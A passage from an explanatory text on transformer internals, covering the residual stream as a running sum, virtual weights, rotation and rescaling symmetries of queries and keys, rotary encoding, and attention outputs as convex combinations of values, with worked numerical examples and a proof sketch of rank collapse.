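If the model learns both e and p, the blocks add nothing to what it can express, because it could store Ae and Bp directly in its tables. They matter more if p is fixed, as with the sine and cosine waves of the original design. Hallam and Tseng's results for classifying long documents loosely agree with this. Joining scored 63.4 per cent against 59.2 for adding with fixed waves, and 60.8 against 62.3 with learned positions. The experiment is weak evidence, because the standard deviations over five runs were between one and three points, and an earlier table in the same paper gives much smaller ones for the same averages.

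Adding e and p reduces twice d_model numbers to d_model, so arbitrary pairs can't be recovered from their sums. But a model has a limited number of tokens and positions, so each pair could still have a different sum. Made of Bugs' *Transformers for software engineers*, a post by a member of Anthropic's interpretability team, assumes that models keep content and position in distinct subspaces. If those subspaces are independent, a later layer can separate the two parts with a matrix. This arrangement is possible, but training isn't guaranteed to find it.

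### The residual stream as a running sum

The outputs of different layers add up in the same way. If x₀ is the embedding and δ₁, δ₂, … are the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks in order, the stream after n blocks is

xₙ = x₀ + δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ

Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all the layers exchange information through it. They say most of the underlying mathematics was already known, and that their contribution was to use it to reverse-engineer models.

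Because the stream is a sum, any later dot product splits into one term per earlier output. Suppose a neuron many layers after the three-head example measures the stream along (1, −1, 0). Its dot products with the heads' write directions are 1, −1 and 0. If we leave out normalisation, the heads contribute 1×2 − 1×3 + 0×0 = −1 to the neuron's input. (The other set of outputs, 1, 2 and 1, also contributes −1, as it must.)

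Elhage and colleagues call these dot products virtual weights. In general, they are the entries of the product of the later layer's input matrix and the earlier layer's output matrix. For one Granite head and either input matrix of a later MLP, that product is a 12,800 × 128 matrix, however many layers lie between them.

A virtual weight of zero rules out a direct effect, but an intermediate layer could still pass the information on. A large virtual weight shows that a direct connection is available, but typical inputs may not use it, and when many directions overlap, some connections will be accidental. Normalisation divides every term in the sum by the same number, but that number depends on the whole stream. Elhage and colleagues therefore treat normalisation as a variable weighting and note that this makes paths through different layers hard to compare.

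In their single-layer models without MLPs, the score of every possible next token is a sum over paths:

scores at position i = W_U xᵢ + Σ_heads Σⱼ αᵢⱼ W_U W_O W_V xⱼ

The first term is the direct path from the current token. Each of the others goes from an earlier token j through one head, with attention weight αᵢⱼ. Since each xⱼ is just an embedding in this model, multiplying out W_U W_O W_V W_E gives a table of how each attended token changes the score of each possible next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the table for one head has 2.5 billion entries.

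The sum also explains some odd errors. The weight a head gives to "keep" depends on the current token, but which next tokens the head promotes through "keep" depends only on "keep". So if one head raises the scores of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise those of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in the expanded tables.

In two-layer models, they used virtual weights to explain induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence. If "Mrs Dursley" has already occurred and the current token is "Mrs", the head attends to the earlier "Dursley" and raises the score of "Dursley" as the next token. It can do this because a head in the first layer has already added information about the preceding token, "Mrs", to the stream at "Dursley". The induction head's W_K includes this information in the key for "Dursley".

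To find such connections, they multiplied the matrices of pairs of heads and compared the size of the product with the sizes of the two factors. A software bug made the published chart miss some connections. The corrected chart still showed the main connection, but it also showed that two of the induction heads used another first-layer head as well, which attended to the last several tokens. In a more direct test, the induction heads successfully continued repeated sequences of random tokens.

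### Competition for dimensions

The stream has the same number of dimensions at every layer, but the number of units that have written to it grows with each layer. Elhage and colleagues describe a 50-layer model with four MLP neurons per stream dimension in each layer, so after 25 layers there are 100 times as many neurons as dimensions. In Granite, the first 20 layers contain 256,000 neurons, about 62 for each of the stream's 4,096 dimensions.

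Information added to a subspace stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues therefore compare dimensions to memory or bandwidth, and suggest that neurons with opposite read and write directions help free those dimensions. They found that, in models with wide streams, token embeddings and unembedding rows were concentrated in a fairly small share of the dimensions, which leaves most of the space for communication between layers. But we can't judge how crowded the stream is from a count of neurons, because the count doesn't measure how many are active at once.

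*Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) describes a related problem in which the sum tends to grow with depth, so each new update becomes smaller relative to the stream. Two recent designs address this by replacing the plain sum.

Attention Residuals give each block a weighted average of earlier outputs, with weights that vary from token to token. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a large language model that uses a version of this design, adding outputs as usual within groups of four transformer layers and then taking weighted averages over the groups. In such a model, we have to multiply the virtual weight between distant layers by a factor that depends on the input.

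Hyper-Connections carry several streams in parallel, usually no more than four, and learn how much each block reads from and writes to each stream. According to *GHC* (2026), several recent large language models use a simplified version.

### Rotating the stream

The stream can be rotated freely, as described earlier, only if every part of the network uses the same rotation. *ARO* (2026) gives the rule for a rotation R. Each matrix W that reads from the stream becomes WRᵀ, and each matrix W that writes to it becomes RW. A reading matrix then computes WRᵀRx = Wx, as before. The rotation cancels before the vector reaches an MLP's nonlinear function, so the function's input is unchanged.

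Apart from its learned gains, RMSNorm scales all directions equally. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which removes the component along (1, 1, …, 1). *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains how to move the subtraction into the neighbouring matrices to get an equivalent model that uses RMSNorm.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) checked the claim in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, using a model with 200 million weights and a simplified RMSNorm. Random rotations changed the loss by far less than retraining from a different random start would.

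Yet the coordinates of trained models are not arbitrary. In an ordinary model of that size, with 1,280 stream coordinates, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates that sometimes took extreme values. If features pointed in random directions, each would be spread over many coordinates, and extreme values in so few of them would be very unlikely. When training or the architecture makes coordinates special in this way, they form a privileged basis.

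To find the cause, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. These models performed as well as ordinary ones, and the extreme values disappeared from the stream. The extreme values reappeared in the coordinates used inside the layers when all the layers shared one rotation, but almost vanished there when each layer had its own. The model therefore doesn't need special coordinates, but something in training produces them.

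The main suspected cause is Adam, a widely used training method that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. A later post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, gives the geometric argument. If we rotate the weights, train, and rotate back, plain gradient descent gives the same model as training without the rotation, but Adam gives a different one.

Separately trained models may also end up with different coordinates. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) reports that small transformers trained independently differ by a nearly random rotation of the residual stream. Fitting that rotation on one batch of activations was enough to transfer feature dictionaries from one model to another. The largest model in the study was Pythia-70m, so the result may not extend to large models.

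### Queries, keys and values

The coordinates inside a head are even less fixed than those of the stream. Take any invertible matrix M of size d_head × d_head, and replace W_Q by MW_Q and W_K by M⁻ᵀW_K, where M⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse. The new query is Mq and the new key is M⁻ᵀk, so their dot product is

(Mq)ᵀ(M⁻ᵀk) = qᵀMᵀM⁻ᵀk = qᵀk

Every score stays the same, and so does every attention weight. M doesn't have to be a rotation, so it can change lengths and angles. Suppose M doubles the first entry of each query and halves the second. The keys then change in the opposite way, and the query (1, 1) becomes (2, 0.5):

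| Key | Before | After | Score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 1) | (0.5, 2) | 2 |
| b | (1, 3) | (0.5, 6) | 4 |
| c | (4, 1) | (2, 2) | 5 |

The head does the same thing before and after the change, even though the distances and angles differ. Before the change, the nearest key to a is b, at a distance of 2, while c is 3 away. Afterwards, c is the nearest at 1.5, and b is 4 away. The angle between a and b shrinks from 27 to 9 degrees.

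Values have the same freedom. For any invertible N, replacing W_V with NW_V and W_O with W_O N⁻¹ leaves the vectors that the head adds to the stream unchanged, because N factors out of the weighted average and N⁻¹ cancels it. The distances between value vectors can still change.

The products W_QᵀW_K and W_O W_V, known as the QK and OV matrices, don't change under any of these replacements. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) also states a theorem in the other direction. It assumes that every head's matrices have full rank and that no two heads in a layer share a QK matrix. Under these assumptions, if two attention layers without position encoding give the same output for every input, they have the same number of heads and the same QK and OV matrices, apart from the order of the heads.

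These matrices still depend on the coordinates of the stream. Rotating the stream by R turns a QK matrix Q into RQRᵀ, which changes its entries but not its singular values. Interpreting a single entry would therefore be a mistake. Multiplying by the embeddings on both sides, as Elhage and colleagues did for first-layer heads, removes this dependence too and gives a table of scores between tokens.

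### What rotary encoding and nonlinearities rule out

Many current models encode position by rotating queries and keys instead of adding position vectors to the stream. Rotary position encoding, or RoPE, divides the entries of each query and key into pairs and turns each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Every pair turns at its own speed. For tokens that are τ positions apart, the score becomes

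xᵀ W_Qᵀ R(τ) W_K y

where R(τ) is the difference between the two rotations. M now has to cancel across R(τ) for every τ. As Tran and colleagues show, this restricts it to rotating each pair and scaling both of its entries by the same factor. The M in the table breaks this rule, because it scales the two entries of one pair differently.

*Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) counts the free numbers in a layer, accounting for heads that share keys. With Granite's head sizes, the count would fall from 524,288 for a layer with separate keys and no RoPE to 1,024 for one with RoPE and eight shared key matrices. The freedom of the values doesn't shrink in the same way, because RoPE acts only on the scores.

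The remaining freedom still lets us change the distances between keys. In a head with two pairs, we could double the first pair of every key and halve the second, then halve the first pair of every query and double the second, without changing any of the scores.

Some models also normalise queries and keys. *WUSH-KV* (2026) finds that, with generic learned gains and RoPE, the only changes that can then pass through are sign flips of each pair, which preserve distances. This result assumes the gains are fixed. Doubling both key gains for a pair and halving the corresponding query gains would also leave the scores unchanged, but it would stretch the keys.

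An elementwise nonlinearity is much more restrictive. If two hidden values in a ReLU MLP are (−1, 2), ReLU turns them into (0, 2). A quarter turn before ReLU would change them to (−2, −1), which become (0, 0), and no later rotation can recover the 2. We can still reorder the neurons, or double a neuron's input weights and bias and halve its output weights, without changing the MLP's output, but we can't mix neurons freely. Without RoPE, single entries of a query or key have no such special status.

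*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) discusses KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to the cosines between them. Two sets of weights that compute exactly the same function in different coordinates can lead KeyDiff to discard different tokens. Yao and colleagues dispute that these cosines explain what the model computes, but not that the method works well in practice.

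They propose a distance that avoids the problem:

d(k₁, k₂)² = average of (q · k₁ − q · k₂)² over the queries that occur

This is the average squared difference between the two keys' scores. If the only query in the table's example were (1, 1), a would be 2 from b and 3 from c before and after the change.

Yao and colleagues accept that training produces one particular set of weights and that the distances between its keys are real facts about it. But they argue that anyone who wants to draw a more general conclusion must first show that the distances stay similar across training runs. The QK matrix counts as a property of the head's function without that check, although what a trained head does with it remains an empirical question.

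## Attention as a weighted average of value vectors

The QK matrix determines a head's scores, but the vector that the head adds to the stream also depends on how those scores become weights and on which vectors the weights average. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, named the procedure scaled dot-product attention. In column notation, the average that one head computes at position i is

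rᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ, where αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ) and sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d_head

The sums run over positions 1 to i, because a decoder-only model can't use later tokens.

### One head, step by step

Suppose a head has d_head = 4 and the text has three tokens, the third of which is the current one. The current token's query is (2, 0, 0, 0), and the three tokens' keys are (2, 0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0). The dot products of the query with the keys are 4, 2 and 0. Dividing them by √d_head = 2 gives scores of 2, 1 and 0.

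Softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

The values also have four entries each. Suppose the last two are always zero, so that we can draw the values in a plane as (4, 0), (0, 4) and (−4, 0). The average is then

0.665 × (4, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 4) + 0.090 × (−4, 0) ≈ (2.30, 0.98)

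Finally, W_O maps this average to a vector that the head adds to the residual stream. Only the first two columns of W_O matter here. If the first three entries of those columns are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), the head adds (2.30, 0.98, 3.28) to the first three entries of the stream.

During training, a model processes every position of a text at once, so the code also computes scores for tokens that come after the current one. Vaswani and colleagues apply a causal mask, which sets those scores to −∞ before the softmax so that their exponentials, and therefore their weights, are zero. Suppose a fourth token had a score of 3. Without the mask, its weight would be 0.64. Deleting that weight after the softmax would leave the other three adding up to only 0.36, whereas masking the score first gives the weights above, which sum to 1. At the second position, the same query would be compared with only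 two keys, giving weights of 0.731 and 0.269, and at the first position the single weight is always 1.

The attention weights depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score multiplies every exponential by e⁵, and this factor cancels in the softmax. Raising one token's score by 1 multiplies its weight relative to any other token's by e, or about 2.72. In a head without rotary encoding, adding the same vector to every key leaves the weights unchanged, because it shifts every score for a given query by the same amount.

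A key's dot product with the query depends only on the key's component in the query's direction. If the third key were (0, 100, 0, 0), it would be far from the other two keys, but its dot product with the query would still be 0 and its weight would still be 0.090.

### Why the scores are divided by √d_head

Vaswani and colleagues justify the division with a short calculation. Suppose the entries of q and k are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The product of two matching entries then has mean 0 and variance 1 × 1 = 1. The dot product adds d_head such products, and the variances of independent numbers add, so

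Var(q · k) = d_head

The dot product's typical size, measured by its standard deviation, is √d_head. Dividing by √d_head makes the standard deviation 1 for heads of any size.

The original transformer had d_head = 64, so an unscaled dot product would have a standard deviation of 8. If two tokens' scores differ by 8, the ratio of their weights is e⁸, or about 2,981 to 1, and the higher-scoring token gets 99.97 per cent of their combined weight. Dividing the scores by √d_head = 8 reduces the gap to 1, and the split becomes 73.1 per cent to 26.9 per cent.

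Very uneven weights hinder training, which relies on small changes in the scores having some effect. The derivative of a weight α with respect to its own score is α(1 − α). With two tokens, this is 0.25 when their scores are equal and about 0.0003 when their scores differ by 8. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such small gradients explained why, with large heads, unscaled dot products had performed worse than additive attention, which computes each score with a small neural network.

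The weight that a gap of 8 gives the top token also depends on the number of tokens. A lemma in *Sessa* (2026) shows that the top token among n gets a weight of at least 1 − δ if its score exceeds the runner-up's by at least log((n − 1)/δ). A gap of 8 is therefore enough for a weight of 99 per cent with up to 30 tokens, but the lemma requires a gap of 13.8 with 10,000 tokens. If the other 9,999 tokens all scored 8 less than the top token, the top token would get only 23 per cent of the weight.

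Dividing by √d_head mainly gives training a good starting point. The independence assumption is reasonable for random weights at the start of training, but not for a trained head, whose queries and keys may line up closely. The division also doesn't prevent a head from learning attention weights as sharp as necessary, since doubling both W_Q and W_K quadruples every score.

### Scores and similarity

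Introductions often describe a score as the similarity between two tokens. The textbook pages in O'Connor begin with a simplified version without W_Q or W_K, in which a token's largest weight will probably be on itself because it is most similar to itself. They still use the word "similarity" in the full version, where it no longer fits.

A head's score for position x attending to position y is xᵀ(W_QᵀW_K)y, apart from the scaling. Suppose the QK matrix, W_QᵀW_K, has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), and take x = (1, 0) and y = (0, 1). The score for x attending to y is 1, but the scores for y attending to x and for x attending to itself are both 0. So a head can score a vector perpendicular to x higher than x itself, and the score can change when the two positions swap roles. This asymmetry is useful for language because predicting "are" requires information about whether the subject is plural, while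 the subject's position doesn't need the same information from the verb. The scores are symmetric only if the QK matrix is, and training doesn't require that.

The length of the key matters too. This is easiest to see through an older statistical method called kernel regression, which Tsai, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Transformer Dissection*, used to reinterpret attention. To estimate an unknown function at a new point x, the Nadaraya–Watson estimator averages the known values yⱼ at the points xⱼ:

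f(x) = Σⱼ K(x, xⱼ) yⱼ / Σⱼ K(x, xⱼ)

The kernel K is usually large for points near x and small for distant ones. Attention has the same form. *Transformer with Fourier Integral Attentions* (2022) spells out the correspondence: the keys are the known points, the values are the known function values, and the query is the new point. The kernel is exp(q · k / √d_head), which we can rewrite as

exp(|q|² / 2√d_head) × exp(|k|² / 2√d_head) × exp(−|q − k|² / 2√d_head)

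The first factor is the same for every token, so it cancels in the softmax. The middle factor is larger for longer keys. The last is the Gaussian kernel, which depends only on the distance between query and key. In the running example, the three keys are at distances of 0, 1 and 2 from the query, so the Gaussian factor alone would give weights of 0.47, 0.36 and 0.17. The first key is also the longest, which raises its weight to 0.665. If all keys had the same length, attention would be ordinary Gaussian kernel regression.

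A statistician normally chooses a kernel in advance and applies it to a fixed sample. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) points out that in a transformer, training tunes the kernel to the task. The sample also changes with every text, because the head computes its keys and values from the current tokens. With a positive kernel, neither method can produce an estimate outside the range of the values it averages.

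### The convex hull of the values

In several dimensions, the attention output lies in the convex hull of the value vectors, which is the set of all their weighted averages with nonnegative weights that sum to one. Softmax weights are positive and sum to one, so the output is always such an average. For the three values in the example, the hull is the triangle with corners (4, 0), (0, 4) and (−4, 0).

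To show that a particular point is out of reach, take the dot product of the output with any vector u:

u · r = Σⱼ αⱼ(u · vⱼ) ≤ the largest u · vⱼ

The dot products of the three value vectors with u = (1, 1) are 4, 4 and −4. The output is a weighted average of these vectors, so its dot product with u can't exceed 4. The point (4, 4) has a dot product of 8 with u, so no query and set of keys can produce it from these values. Because the output is a weighted average, it also can't be longer than the longest value vector.

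The point (0, 0) is a borderline case. It lies on the edge of the triangle, halfway between (4, 0) and (−4, 0), so it requires a weight of exactly zero on the middle token. But an exponential is never zero. Weights of 0.4995, 0.001 and 0.4995 would give (0, 0.004), and smaller middle weights would come closer, but softmax reaches the edge only as a limit. (A computer may round a tiny weight down to zero.)

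Richter and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Normalized Attention Without Probability Cage*, described the hull as a cage for the output. They proved that no convex combination can represent exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, although a network with several heads and layers can. They conjectured that this constraint makes models harder to train. In their tests on synthetic tasks, models with softmax attention learned, but over a narrower range of settings than models without the constraint.

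In a decoder-only model, the convex hull that contains the attention output grows along the text. *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation* (Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar, 2023) states as a lemma that the output at position i lies in the convex hull of the first i value vectors. In the example, this hull is a single point at the first position, a line segment at the second and the triangle at the third. With n tokens, it has at most n − 1 dimensions.

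### Very flat and very sharp weights

Multiplying the query by a number β multiplies every score by β. This moves the output along a path inside the triangle:

| β | Scores | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | (0, 1.33) |
| 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.507, 0.307, 0.186 | (1.28, 1.23) |
| 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | (2.30, 0.98) |
| 4 | 8, 4, 0 | 0.982, 0.018, 0.0003 | (3.93, 0.07) |

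A zero query gives every token the same weight, as *Don't Read Everything* (2026) notes, so the output is the mean of the values. An untrained head is usually close to this state, because its scores start near zero. Richter and Wattenhofer point out that this averaging shortens the output, since the mean of n independent random vectors centred on zero is shorter than a typical one of them by a factor of about √n. With 100 tokens, the head's output starts at about a tenth of the length of a single value. An untrained transformer of the original design therefore gives relatively more weight to the current token in a long text than in a short one.

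As the softmax sharpens, the output approaches the value of the token with the highest score, or the mean of the tied tokens' values if there is a tie. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) bounds the remaining distance by the largest distance between any two values, multiplied by the sum of exp(−gap) over the other tokens, where a token's gap is how far its score falls below the top score. For β = 4 in the example, the bound is 8 × (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁸) ≈ 0.15, and the actual distance from (4, 0) is 0.10.

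The limit is always the value whose key gives the highest score. Fel and colleagues describe it as a corner of the hull, but it can also be a value inside the hull. If a fourth token had the value (0, 1), which is inside the triangle, and also had the highest score, the output would approach (0, 1).

The limit must be a corner in the simplified model of Alcalde, Geshkovski and Ruiz-Balet (2025), in *Attention's forward pass and Frank-Wolfe*. In their main analysis, the head averages the token vectors themselves, apart from a scale factor. Each score is then a linear function of the vector being averaged, and a linear function on a hull always reaches its maximum at a corner. If the QK matrix is also symmetric, the update is a step of the Frank–Wolfe method, a classical optimisation procedure that repeatedly moves part of the way towards a corner. Alcalde and colleagues also prove results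 about many such layers.

For a text of a given length, a trained model's attention weights can't get arbitrarily close to 0 or 1, as they would in the sharp limit. Normalisation fixes the length of the vectors from which the head computes its queries and keys, apart from the effect of the learned gains, so once the model's weights are fixed, the scores have a maximum size.

### Which parts of the hull a query can reach

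The hull contains every output that some set of positive weights would give. A particular set of keys may not allow all those weights.

In the example, all three keys lie on one line, so only the first entry of the query matters. The middle key is halfway between the other two, so its score is always the mean of theirs. If a is the first entry of the query, the weight of the middle token is

1 / (e^(a/2) + 1 + e^(−a/2))

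This is at most 1/3, a value reached only when a = 0. As a varies, the output traces a curve from near (−4, 0) through (0, 1.33) to near (4, 0). It cannot reach the rest of the triangle, including interior points such as (0, 3). If we could choose the scores freely, the output could approach (0, 0), but with these keys it always stays at least 1.33 away.

The same thing happens to any token whose key is a weighted average of the other keys. Its score is the same weighted average of the other scores, so it can't exceed all of them. Similarly, *Stolen Probability* (2020) proves that in the softmax at the output of a language model, a word whose vector lies inside the hull of the other word vectors can never be the most probable next word. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022) describes an earlier finding that this effect began to fade as the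 vectors grew to 200 dimensions, and concludes that such words are rare in released models. These results concern a fixed set of word vectors, whereas an attention head has new keys for every text.

The number of query dimensions sets a more general limit. To produce every possible set of weights on n tokens, a head needs n − 1 score differences that can vary freely, but the scores depend on only the d_head numbers in the query. In any text longer than 129 tokens, there are some weight patterns that a head with 128 query dimensions cannot produce.

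Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues (2020), in *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models*, asked the related question of whether we can choose W_Q and W_K for a given text to produce any table of positive weights for all positions at once. They proved that we can if the head has at least as many dimensions as the text has tokens and the token vectors are linearly independent. With fewer dimensions, this is impossible for some texts and tables. Their counterexample has two one-dimensional token vectors, 1 and 0. The second token's query is always 0, so it gives both tokens a weight of 0.5 and can't give them 0.75 and 0.25, whatever W_Q and W_K are.

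They also compared versions of BERT-large, a 24-layer language model with a width of 1,024, that had 8, 16 and 32 heads. The total number of parameters stayed the same, so more heads meant smaller heads. Scores on a question-answering test fell from 90.9 with 8 heads to 90.6 with 16 and 90.4 with 32. This fits the theory, but the drop is small, and the number of heads changed along with their size. More persuasively, they found that models half as wide could match BERT-large when head size no longer depended on the model's width.

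The bottleneck can be much more severe on tasks designed to expose it. One such task is in-context regression, in which a model has to infer a numerical rule from examples in its prompt. *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* (2025) reports that transformers of various sizes failed at this task unless the head dimension was nearly as large as the input dimension. Compressing these inputs loses information the task needs, which may happen less often with ordinary text.

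An unreachable set of weights does not always mean an unreachable output, because different weights can have the same average. Suppose a head with d_head = 2 has four keys at the corners of a square, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and its values are identical to its keys. For the query (q₁, q₂), the output works out as

(tanh(q₁/√2), tanh(q₂/√2))

Because tanh takes every value strictly between −1 and 1, the output can be any point inside the square. But the product of the weights at one pair of opposite corners always equals the product at the other pair, so the head can't put nearly half of its weight on each of two opposite corners. That pattern would give an output near (0, 0), which the head can produce exactly by weighting all four corners equally.

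*Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) notes that the attention-weighted average of the keys is the gradient of log Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ) with respect to the query. By a standard result that *Exponential Varieties* (2014) restates, this gradient reaches every interior point of the keys' convex hull exactly once as q varies, provided the keys don't all lie in a lower-dimensional affine subspace. So if a head's values are the same as its keys, it can output every interior point of the hull even when the query has few dimensions. In the three-token example, the values differ from the keys, and the head can't reach most of the triangle.

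### What rotary encoding changes

Rotary encoding turns queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions, but it doesn't turn the values.

Suppose the first two entries in the running example form a pair that turns by 60 degrees per position. The first token is two positions before the current one, so the angle between its key and the query becomes 120 degrees, and their dot product changes from 4 to 4 × cos 120° = −2. The second token's dot product changes from 2 to 2 × cos 60° = 1, and the third token's is still 0. The scaled scores are now −1, 0.5 and 0, the weights are 0.122, 0.547 and 0.331, and the output becomes (−0.84, 2.19).

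The values haven't moved, so the output is still in the same triangle. But the turned keys no longer lie on one line, so the middle token can now get more than a third of the weight. A suitable query could put the output at any point inside the triangle.

In the original transformer, position could also affect the values, because W_V acts on the sum of the token and position vectors. With rotary encoding, a value contains information about position only if earlier layers have added it to the stream.

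### Several heads together

Averaging blurs information from different tokens, which Vaswani and colleagues gave as a reason for using several heads. Geometrically, extra heads enlarge the set of possible outputs.

The Minkowski sum of two sets is the set of all vectors formed by adding a member of one to a member of the other. Suppose W_O leaves the first head's triangle unchanged. A second head attends to the same three tokens, and its values after its own output matrix are (0, 0), (0, 4) and (0, 0). Their hull is the vertical segment from (0, 0) to (0, 4). Sliding the triangle along this segment traces out the Minkowski sum, a pentagon with corners (−4, 0), (4, 0), (4, 4), (0, 8) and (−4, 4). The first head alone could not approach the corner (4, 4). The layer approaches it when the first head puts nearly all of its weight on the first token and the second head puts nearly all of its weight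 on the second.

As noted earlier, multiplying the values by W_O before averaging gives the same result as multiplying afterwards, so each head's contribution lies in the convex hull of its transformed values. The layer adds these contributions, so the total lies in the Minkowski sum of the hulls. Balestriero and colleagues proved this for language models. Fel and colleagues later proved it for a vision model, then proposed a hypothesis about features as convex regions that goes beyond this result.

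The layer may reach only part of the Minkowski sum. If the two heads in the example had the same QK matrix, they would always have the same attention weights. Adding their values token by token would then give (4, 0), (0, 8) and (−4, 0), and every output would lie in the triangle with these vertices. The triangle's area is 32, compared with 48 for the pentagon, and it excludes (4, 4).

Fel and colleagues state that the outputs fill the whole sum if each head can produce any set of positive weights. Strictly, the outputs can approach some boundary points but not reach them. The heads' weights must also be able to vary independently of each other, which is a separate requirement because all the queries at a position come from the same stream vector.

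### Linear only while the weights are fixed

When the attention weights are fixed, a head's output is linear in its values. Doubling the values doubles the output, and adding a vector to every value adds the same vector to the output. The expansion of a model into paths through its heads, described earlier, relies on this linearity.

But the head computes its queries and keys from the same stream vectors as its values, so a change in the stream usually changes the weights as well. Suppose we could double every stream vector in the example without normalisation undoing the change. The queries, keys and values would all double, so the scores would quadruple from 2, 1 and 0 to 8, 4 and 0, and the output would be (7.85, 0.14). A linear function would have given twice the original output, which is (4.60, 1.96).

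For a small change δ in the query, the output changes by approximately

Σⱼ αⱼ(vⱼ − r) ((kⱼ − k̄) · δ) / √d_head

where k̄ is the attention-weighted average of the keys. This measures how the keys and values vary together under the current weights. *Emergence of the transformer architecture as the score of entropic laws* (2026) derives the special case in which the head averages the token vectors themselves, where the expression becomes their covariance multiplied by a matrix. In the example, raising the first entry of the query from 2 to 2.1 moves the output by about (0.08, −0.03), although the values haven't changed. When one token has nearly all the weight, there is almost no variation left and the output hardly responds to the query. This is the same flattening of the gradient that scaling is meant to avoid.

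An analysis that holds the attention weights fixed captures how changing a token affects what the head copies from it, but not how the change affects the amount of attention each token receives.

### What the hull does not bound

The hull restricts only the output of one head, not the stream to which that output is added. If the stream at the current position is (2, 1) and the head adds (2.30, 0.98), the result is (4.30, 1.98), which is outside the triangle. The triangle's corners are values, not the stream vectors they come from, and W_V and W_O can stretch, turn or flatten the triangle. If the head can't reach (4, 4) from these values, the model could learn other values or use the MLP that follows to map another point to (4, 4).

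*Settling* (2026) describes a case in which being limited to the hull would cause a real problem. A system is steering a car that is approaching an obstacle. One value means "pass on the left", another means "pass on the right", and the system uses their average directly as its steering command. Equal weights would steer the car into the obstacle, and nothing in the averaging step would prevent this. *Settling* warns against extending the argument to whole transformers, because later nonlinear layers can turn an average back into one of the valid options. In a language model, the final choice of a single token can also do this. If the last vector gives "left" and "right" equal probability, the model still outputs one word or the other.

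## What is proved about averaging, once and over many layers

A head's output lies in the convex hull of its values. If many layers in a row average the same tokens, the hull may shrink until the tokens are hard to tell apart.

### Two tokens with fixed weights

Suppose two tokens are the single numbers 10 and 0, and each layer replaces each token with 0.7 times itself plus 0.3 times the other. The first layer gives 7 and 3, and the second gives 5.8 and 4.2. For any two tokens x and y, the new difference is

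(0.7x + 0.3y) − (0.3x + 0.7y) = 0.4(x − y)

Each layer multiplies the difference by 0.4, so about 1 per cent is left after five layers. The mean stays at 5.

A real layer adds the average to the old vector instead of replacing it. The tokens become 1.7x + 0.3y and 0.3x + 1.7y. Their difference grows by a factor of 1.4 but their mean doubles, so each layer multiplies the difference relative to the mean by 0.7. This relative difference falls to 17 per cent of its original size after five layers and to 1 per cent after 13.

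The outcome also depends on the OV matrix, because a layer that subtracts the average can make tokens less alike relative to their mean. Suppose the matrix multiplies the average by −0.5 before the layer adds it. The difference between tokens then shrinks to 0.8 times its size while the mean halves, so the difference relative to the mean grows by a factor of 1.6.

### Rank collapse in pure attention

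Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, studied networks made only of attention layers, with no MLPs and no skip connections, which are the additions that carry each token's old vector forward. To measure the spread r of the tokens, they subtract the same vector from every token, chosen to make the total remainder as small as possible, and take the size of that remainder. If r is zero, all the tokens are identical and their matrix has rank at most one, so the process of tokens becoming identical is called rank collapse.

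For L layers with H heads each, they proved that

r_L ≤ c^((3^L − 1)/2) × r₀^(3^L), where c = 4βH/√d_head

and β limits the combined size of the QK and OV matrices in every head. For one layer, this is r₁ ≤ c r₀³. A second layer cubes the result again, giving r₂ ≤ c⁴r₀⁹. The exponent of r₀ triples with every layer, which makes the rate doubly exponential. With fixed weights, as in the two-token example, the decay is only exponential.

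The cube comes from the way attention weights depend on the tokens. Write each token as m + δᵢ, where m is the common vector and δᵢ is a small deviation. With QK matrix Q, the score of position i for token j has four terms:

mᵀQm + δᵢᵀQm + mᵀQδⱼ + δᵢᵀQδⱼ

The first two terms are the same for every j, so they cancel in the softmax. The third affects the weights in the same way at every position. Only the last makes one position's weights differ from another's, and it is of order r². These differences multiply the deviations δⱼ, of order r, so the outputs differ by an amount of order r³. As the tokens become more alike, their attention weights do too, so the tokens converge faster at the next step.

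We can see this with the tokens 0.5 and −0.5, if each score is the product of the two numbers. One layer turns them into ±0.12, a second into ±0.0018 and a third into ±0.000000006. With fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3, they would still be ±0.032 after three layers.

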